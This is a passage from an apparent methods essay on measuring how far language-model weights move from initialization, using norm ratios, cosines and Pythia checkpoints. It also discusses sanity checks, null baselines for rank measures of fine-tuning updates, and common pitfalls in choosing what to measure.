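| What training does | r | c | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Halves every weight | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replaces the weights with unrelated ones of the same length | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Triples every weight | 3 | 1 | 2 |
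| Replaces the weights with unrelated ones three times as long | 3 | 0 | 3.16 |

A matrix that only grew can therefore end up further from its initial values than one that training replaced entirely. A relative distance above 1.41 does not show that training erased the initial weights, so researchers should also report r and c.

The simple baseline here is to predict the distance from the norms alone. If the final weights are unrelated to the initial weights, c is 0 and the distance is √(1 + r²). A distance curve that matches this prediction gives no information beyond a plot of the norms. Conjecture noticed that some of its distance curves followed the norms very closely.

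Pythia also provides a way to check a measurement script against a known answer. Its embedding matrix has a few spare rows that correspond to no token. The training data never affect these rows and weight decay only shrinks them, so their direction should not change. In three related models, Tang and colleagues found cosines above 0.999999997 between the rows at the first training step and the same rows at the last. A script that gives a much lower value has a bug.

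The curve should cover training steps, layers and model widths. Only 50 of the 148 parameter arrays in Pythia-160M start from random values. Some parameters need separate treatment. For example, biases typically start at zero, so calculating their relative distance would require dividing by zero.

Results can also depend on the method of measurement. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, base all their other principles on this one. One of their examples is activation patching, in which a researcher swaps activations between a normal run of the network and a run with a corrupted input, then checks how the output changes. The result can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and which metric they use to score the change. Trying at least two kinds of corruption and two metrics would show how much a finding depends on these choices.

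### Search under other names

Theorists discuss small weight movements as "lazy training" or the "neural tangent kernel regime". *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) says that in this regime the parameters barely move and the network's internal representations stay essentially frozen, but that practical networks often operate far from it. The theory concerns very wide networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a weight matrix of width m moves by at most a small multiple of √m. The matrix starts with a length of about m, so it moves by at most a small multiple of 1/√m relative to its starting length, and quadrupling the width halves this bound.

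Experimenters use other terms, such as "distance from initialization", "weight shift" and "displacement". Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) called their plots "basic telemetry" in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*. Three years before Conjecture proposed something similar, they measured both the distance and the cosine similarity between the current weights and the starting weights, but only in small image classifiers and only for the first 4,000 training steps. They found that the weights changed fastest in the first ten steps.

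*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) followed the language model T5-base through 104 checkpoints and found that the parameter norm grew with the square root of the number of training steps. The cosine between consecutive checkpoints rapidly approached 1, but the model could still have ended far from its start. If all 103 cosines were 0.99 and each turn went in a new direction, the first and last checkpoints would have a cosine of only about 0.36.

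*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) subtracted the initial values of products of attention matrices from their trained values, including in a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text. It found that the change was concentrated in fewer directions than the initial weights, but this result doesn't measure how large the change was.

Conjecture's sequel came closest to following Conjecture's own suggestion, measuring how far weights moved from their starting values in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The MLP weights moved away quickly, were furthest from the start between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then came slightly closer or levelled off. The sequel does not give cosines or divide the distances by the starting norm. Its "checkpoint 0" may also be a model that had already trained for 1,000 steps, because the sequel describes 142 checkpoints saved every 1,000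 steps, and a run of 143,000 steps would produce 144 if the untrained model were included. Frankle and colleagues' results suggest that those first 1,000 steps matter.

Several pieces of the answer appeared in 2026:

- *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) tracks the typical size of the weights in five Pythia models. In the smallest, the attention output weights peaked near step 10,000 and then shrank by 46%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they were still growing at the end.
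- *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) tabulates displacements from random initialization and norms for each part of its sequence classifiers.
- *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) reports an average relative shift of about 0.34 in attention weights during language training, but those models had already trained on synthetic grammars or music.

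The most direct evidence on whether the smallest GPT-2's weights barely moved during training comes from a paper on a different question. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why different training algorithms produce models whose losses differ by nearly the same amount on every token. To rule out lazy training as the explanation, they trained 124-million-parameter GPT models with six algorithms and measured the cosine similarity between the trained and starting weights. Both the weights and the hidden states had moved substantially within 5,000 steps. The smallest GPT-2 has the same number of parameters, so this is strong evidence that its weights also moved substantially, although its training recipe was different.

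They put relative distances in an appendix and used a different formula, which divides by the average of the starting and final lengths instead of the starting length. If the weights became unrelated to their starting values and three times as long, this formula would give 1.58 instead of 3.16. Anyone combining results from several papers has to convert them to the same formula first.

The search found no table that gives r, c and relative distance for each type of matrix, from the true start to the end of training, across a family of language models. The files needed to make one are public. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), for instance, uses 32 checkpoints each from Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and from OLMo-2-7B. Someone may still have made the measurement privately. In the comments on Conjecture's sequel, one of its researchers said they had run similar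 analyses on internal models but could not say much about them.

### Write down what each view predicts

Predictions are most useful when rival views disagree about them. Hu and colleagues describe an example from research on mice. Before a planned movement, both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. Each half might sustain its own activity, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, neither recovered before the movement was due. The first result alone could have meant that each half recovers by itself, but the two results together suggest that the intact half restored the silenced one.

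For weight movement, a third view lies between lazy training and complete forgetting. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that with weight decay, the final weights are a weighted sum of the starting weights and all the updates. If η is the average learning rate, λ the weight decay setting and T the number of steps, the starting weights' share is about:

w = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

In a hypothetical run with learning rate η = 0.0003, weight decay λ = 0.01 and T = 143,000 steps, the fraction w of an initial weight that remains after decay alone is 0.65. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.014. We can measure w directly in the spare rows of Pythia's embedding matrix, because only weight decay changes them.

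If the updates are unrelated to the starting weights, the cosine with the start is w ÷ r. A lower cosine means training has actively removed part of the starting weights. The table uses w = 0.65 and, in the last two rows, assumes that the weights double in length.

| View | Cosine with the start | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy training | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Updates unrelated to the start | 0.33 | 1.92 |
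| Training erases the start | 0 | 2.24 |

The cosine separates the last two views much better than the distance does. Two unrelated 768-by-768 weight matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.001, so a cosine of 0.33 would be unmistakable.

A cosine of 0.05 would also be unmistakable, although the start would then account for only 0.25% of the final weights' squared length. A model can therefore move far from its start while the start remains detectable. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives evidence that token preferences set by the random seed are still detectable after training.

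Model width gives another prediction. If the relative distance shrank in proportion to the theoretical limit, it would be about 2.3 times smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which has a width of 4,096, than in Pythia-160M, which has a width of 768. The models also differ in depth and learning rate, so a modest difference in distance would be hard to interpret.

A commenter on Conjecture's sequel wrote predictions for a more ambitious experiment, which would start a new model with weights drawn from a trained model's distribution. If the new model trained much faster, the distribution would matter. If it trained at the usual speed, the distribution would probably be a side effect of learning. If it trained worse, something would be wrong with the experiment or with people's understanding. One of the sequel's researchers expected a slight speed-up early in training. Three years later, *Complexity-Guided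 Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested a related idea and found that copying only the coarse shape or scale of trained weights' singular values did not reliably improve training.

### Rank the candidates

A rough score is enough to decide what to measure first:

score = claims that depend on the answer × chance that the answer changes them ÷ cost

Here are some invented estimates for three candidates.

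| Measurement | Claims | Chance of changing them | Hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, c and distance in Pythia-160M | 2 | 5% | 2 | 0.05 |
| The same across Pythia sizes | 3 | 30% | 10 | 0.09 |
| Training from a trained model's weight distribution | 2 | 40% | 500 | 0.002 |

Measuring a single small model is unlikely to change anything because Zhang and colleagues have already shown large movements at that size. Measuring the curve across sizes could also test a guess from Conjecture's sequel, that larger models stay closer to their starting distribution. The first two scores are close and the estimates are crude, but the order hardly matters here because the small model is also the first point on the curve.

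Naming the people who would act differently depending on the answer helps in counting the claims. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, start their checklist for researchers similarly, by asking for a specific problem, an audience and a concrete action. They argue that practical value should be a core criterion for judging interpretability research. Weight movement ranks low by that standard, because it mainly interests theorists and people who design initializations. But they also say that exploratory work is essential for the field, so a low rank is no reason to skip a measurement that takes an afternoon.

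### Run the smallest version

The smallest version needs three public files for Pythia-160M: step 0, step 1 and the final checkpoint. The researcher computes r, c and the relative distance for each of the 50 randomly initialized arrays. The same script should give a relative distance of about 1.41 for two independent initializations and a cosine of almost exactly 1 for the spare embedding rows. The learning rate is zero in the first step, so the files for step 0 and step 1 should be identical.

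That last check matters because some public models fail it. Tang and colleagues examined three variants of Pythia-160M that were supposed to have different starting weights but see the same data in the same order. At step 0, their weights differed from the original model's by the expected √2. At step 1, they matched the original's exactly, so something had reset them. A researcher who measured from step 0 would therefore be comparing against weights the model never trained from, would get a cosine of about 0, and would wrongly conclude that training had erased the starting weights.

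Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, caught a similar problem by computing a cosine. The released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model and 0.995 with another checkpoint in the same collection, which was evidently the correct base model. The rank measure Altaf was studying would not have revealed the mistake, because it gave 0.077 for the mismatched pair and 0.080 for the correct one.

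Rounding can also distort measurements. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format that can change each value by up to about 0.4%. This hardly affects a relative distance of 1, but it can hide the small changes made by fine-tuning. In Altaf's first experiments, which kept the weights in this format during training, 77–98% of the weights never changed.

The published data should include r and c for every array at every checkpoint, so others can convert them to whichever distance they prefer. The data should also include the exact version of each file, as Altaf does for OLMo. An unsurprising result is worth publishing too, because it saves the next person the search.

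### Signs of a gap

Papers that always compare a metric with the same weak reference are a warning sign. Several studies had described fine-tuning updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, as having high or nearly full rank, which suggests a change spread across almost every available direction. Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest and got 97% of the maximum for one update. Pure noise scored 99.6%, which makes full rank a weak reference even though it seems the obvious one.

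A second measure, stable rank, divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared value. Suppose a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. The count is 100, while the stable rank is about 2. Altaf's update was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. Both measures are correct, since the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

Without this reference, other researchers had argued that training a base model into a chatbot is superficial, because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights. When Altaf added a random update of the same size to a model, the effective rank again barely changed, but the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 60% to 5%.

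Another sign that a measurement is missing is an assumption that papers support only by citing a toy model or a theorem about an extreme case. Examples are the assumption that training is lazy, for which the proofs require very wide networks, and the assumption that features occur independently, which came from the toy model of superposition.

A gap may also exist where researchers have tested only one value of a variable, such as a single random seed, model size or dataset. Orgad and colleagues' checklist includes whether results hold across seeds and settings. Running new seeds can take a lot of compute, but sometimes existing models will do. One commenter suggested comparing the Pythia models trained on the full dataset with those trained on a version without duplicates. The two datasets are similar enough that the second set of models can serve as a rough repeat.

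Defaults that nobody varies are harder to notice because papers may not mention them. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M using the same nominal settings in two versions of the same software. The learning rate reached its minimum around step 115,000 in one version but kept falling until step 143,000 in the other. They discovered the difference because the spare embedding rows had shrunk by different amounts.

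Authors sometimes point to a gap themselves. In Conjecture's sequel, the researchers report that the distances of some attention weights changed abruptly around step 20,000 for reasons they did not understand. They asked in the comments whether the learning rate's warm-up ended there. A Pythia developer replied that warm-up ended after 10% of training, at about step 14,300, and that they knew of nothing special at step 20,000. Finding the cause is a good candidate for a small project because the question is narrow, the models are public, and one explanation already looks unlikely.

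### How the search goes wrong

The most common mistake is rediscovery. Several groups, for example, separately found and named the same large outliers. Rediscovery doesn't always make a project worthless. Altaf notes that statisticians were comparing data with noise in 1965, and that two earlier papers had compared fine-tuning updates with noise. That left the narrower contribution of making the comparison separately for each rank measure and adding controls for the training data.

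A null can be too easy to beat. Ordinary trained weights are more concentrated than noise, and so is the difference between two unrelated models, so beating noise does not show that an update is special. Altaf used a better control, which was to fine-tune the same model in the same way on other text. Instructions produced a stable rank of 0.097 and Wikipedia articles 0.093, so the concentration was not a sign of learning to follow instructions. Text with its words in random order produced the most concentrated update, at 0.042. The earlier tests of SAE errors had a similar flaw, because their random noise was spread over directions that real activations rarely use.

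Some new measurements would not change anyone's mind. Conjecture's researchers tried to fit Gaussian, logistic and power-law curves to Pythia's weights, and a commenter proposed Student's t distribution. A better fit would matter if some theory of training predicted one of these curves and ruled out the others, but nobody in the discussion offered such a theory.

A measurement can also repeat what an easier one has already shown. Tang and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could predict how strongly one model would pass a preference on to another. On its own, the vector's effect explained 63% of the variation in the transfer ranking. The strength of the first model's own preference, which takes far less work to measure, explained 74%. Adding the steering vector raised that figure by only 0.3 percentage points.

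Finally, people who look for missing checks may want the famous method to lose, and so tune the baseline harder than the method. Tang and colleagues' work on training algorithms shows how much tuning can matter. Blank and colleagues had suggested that preferences pass between models only with adaptive algorithms such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues found that plain gradient descent worked at least as well when they trained a small set of added weights, but its best learning rate was several hundred times higher, so at any single learning rate one of the two would have looked useless. To guard against uneven tuning, the researcher can write down the number of trials for each side, and the rule for choosing between settings, before seeing any test results.
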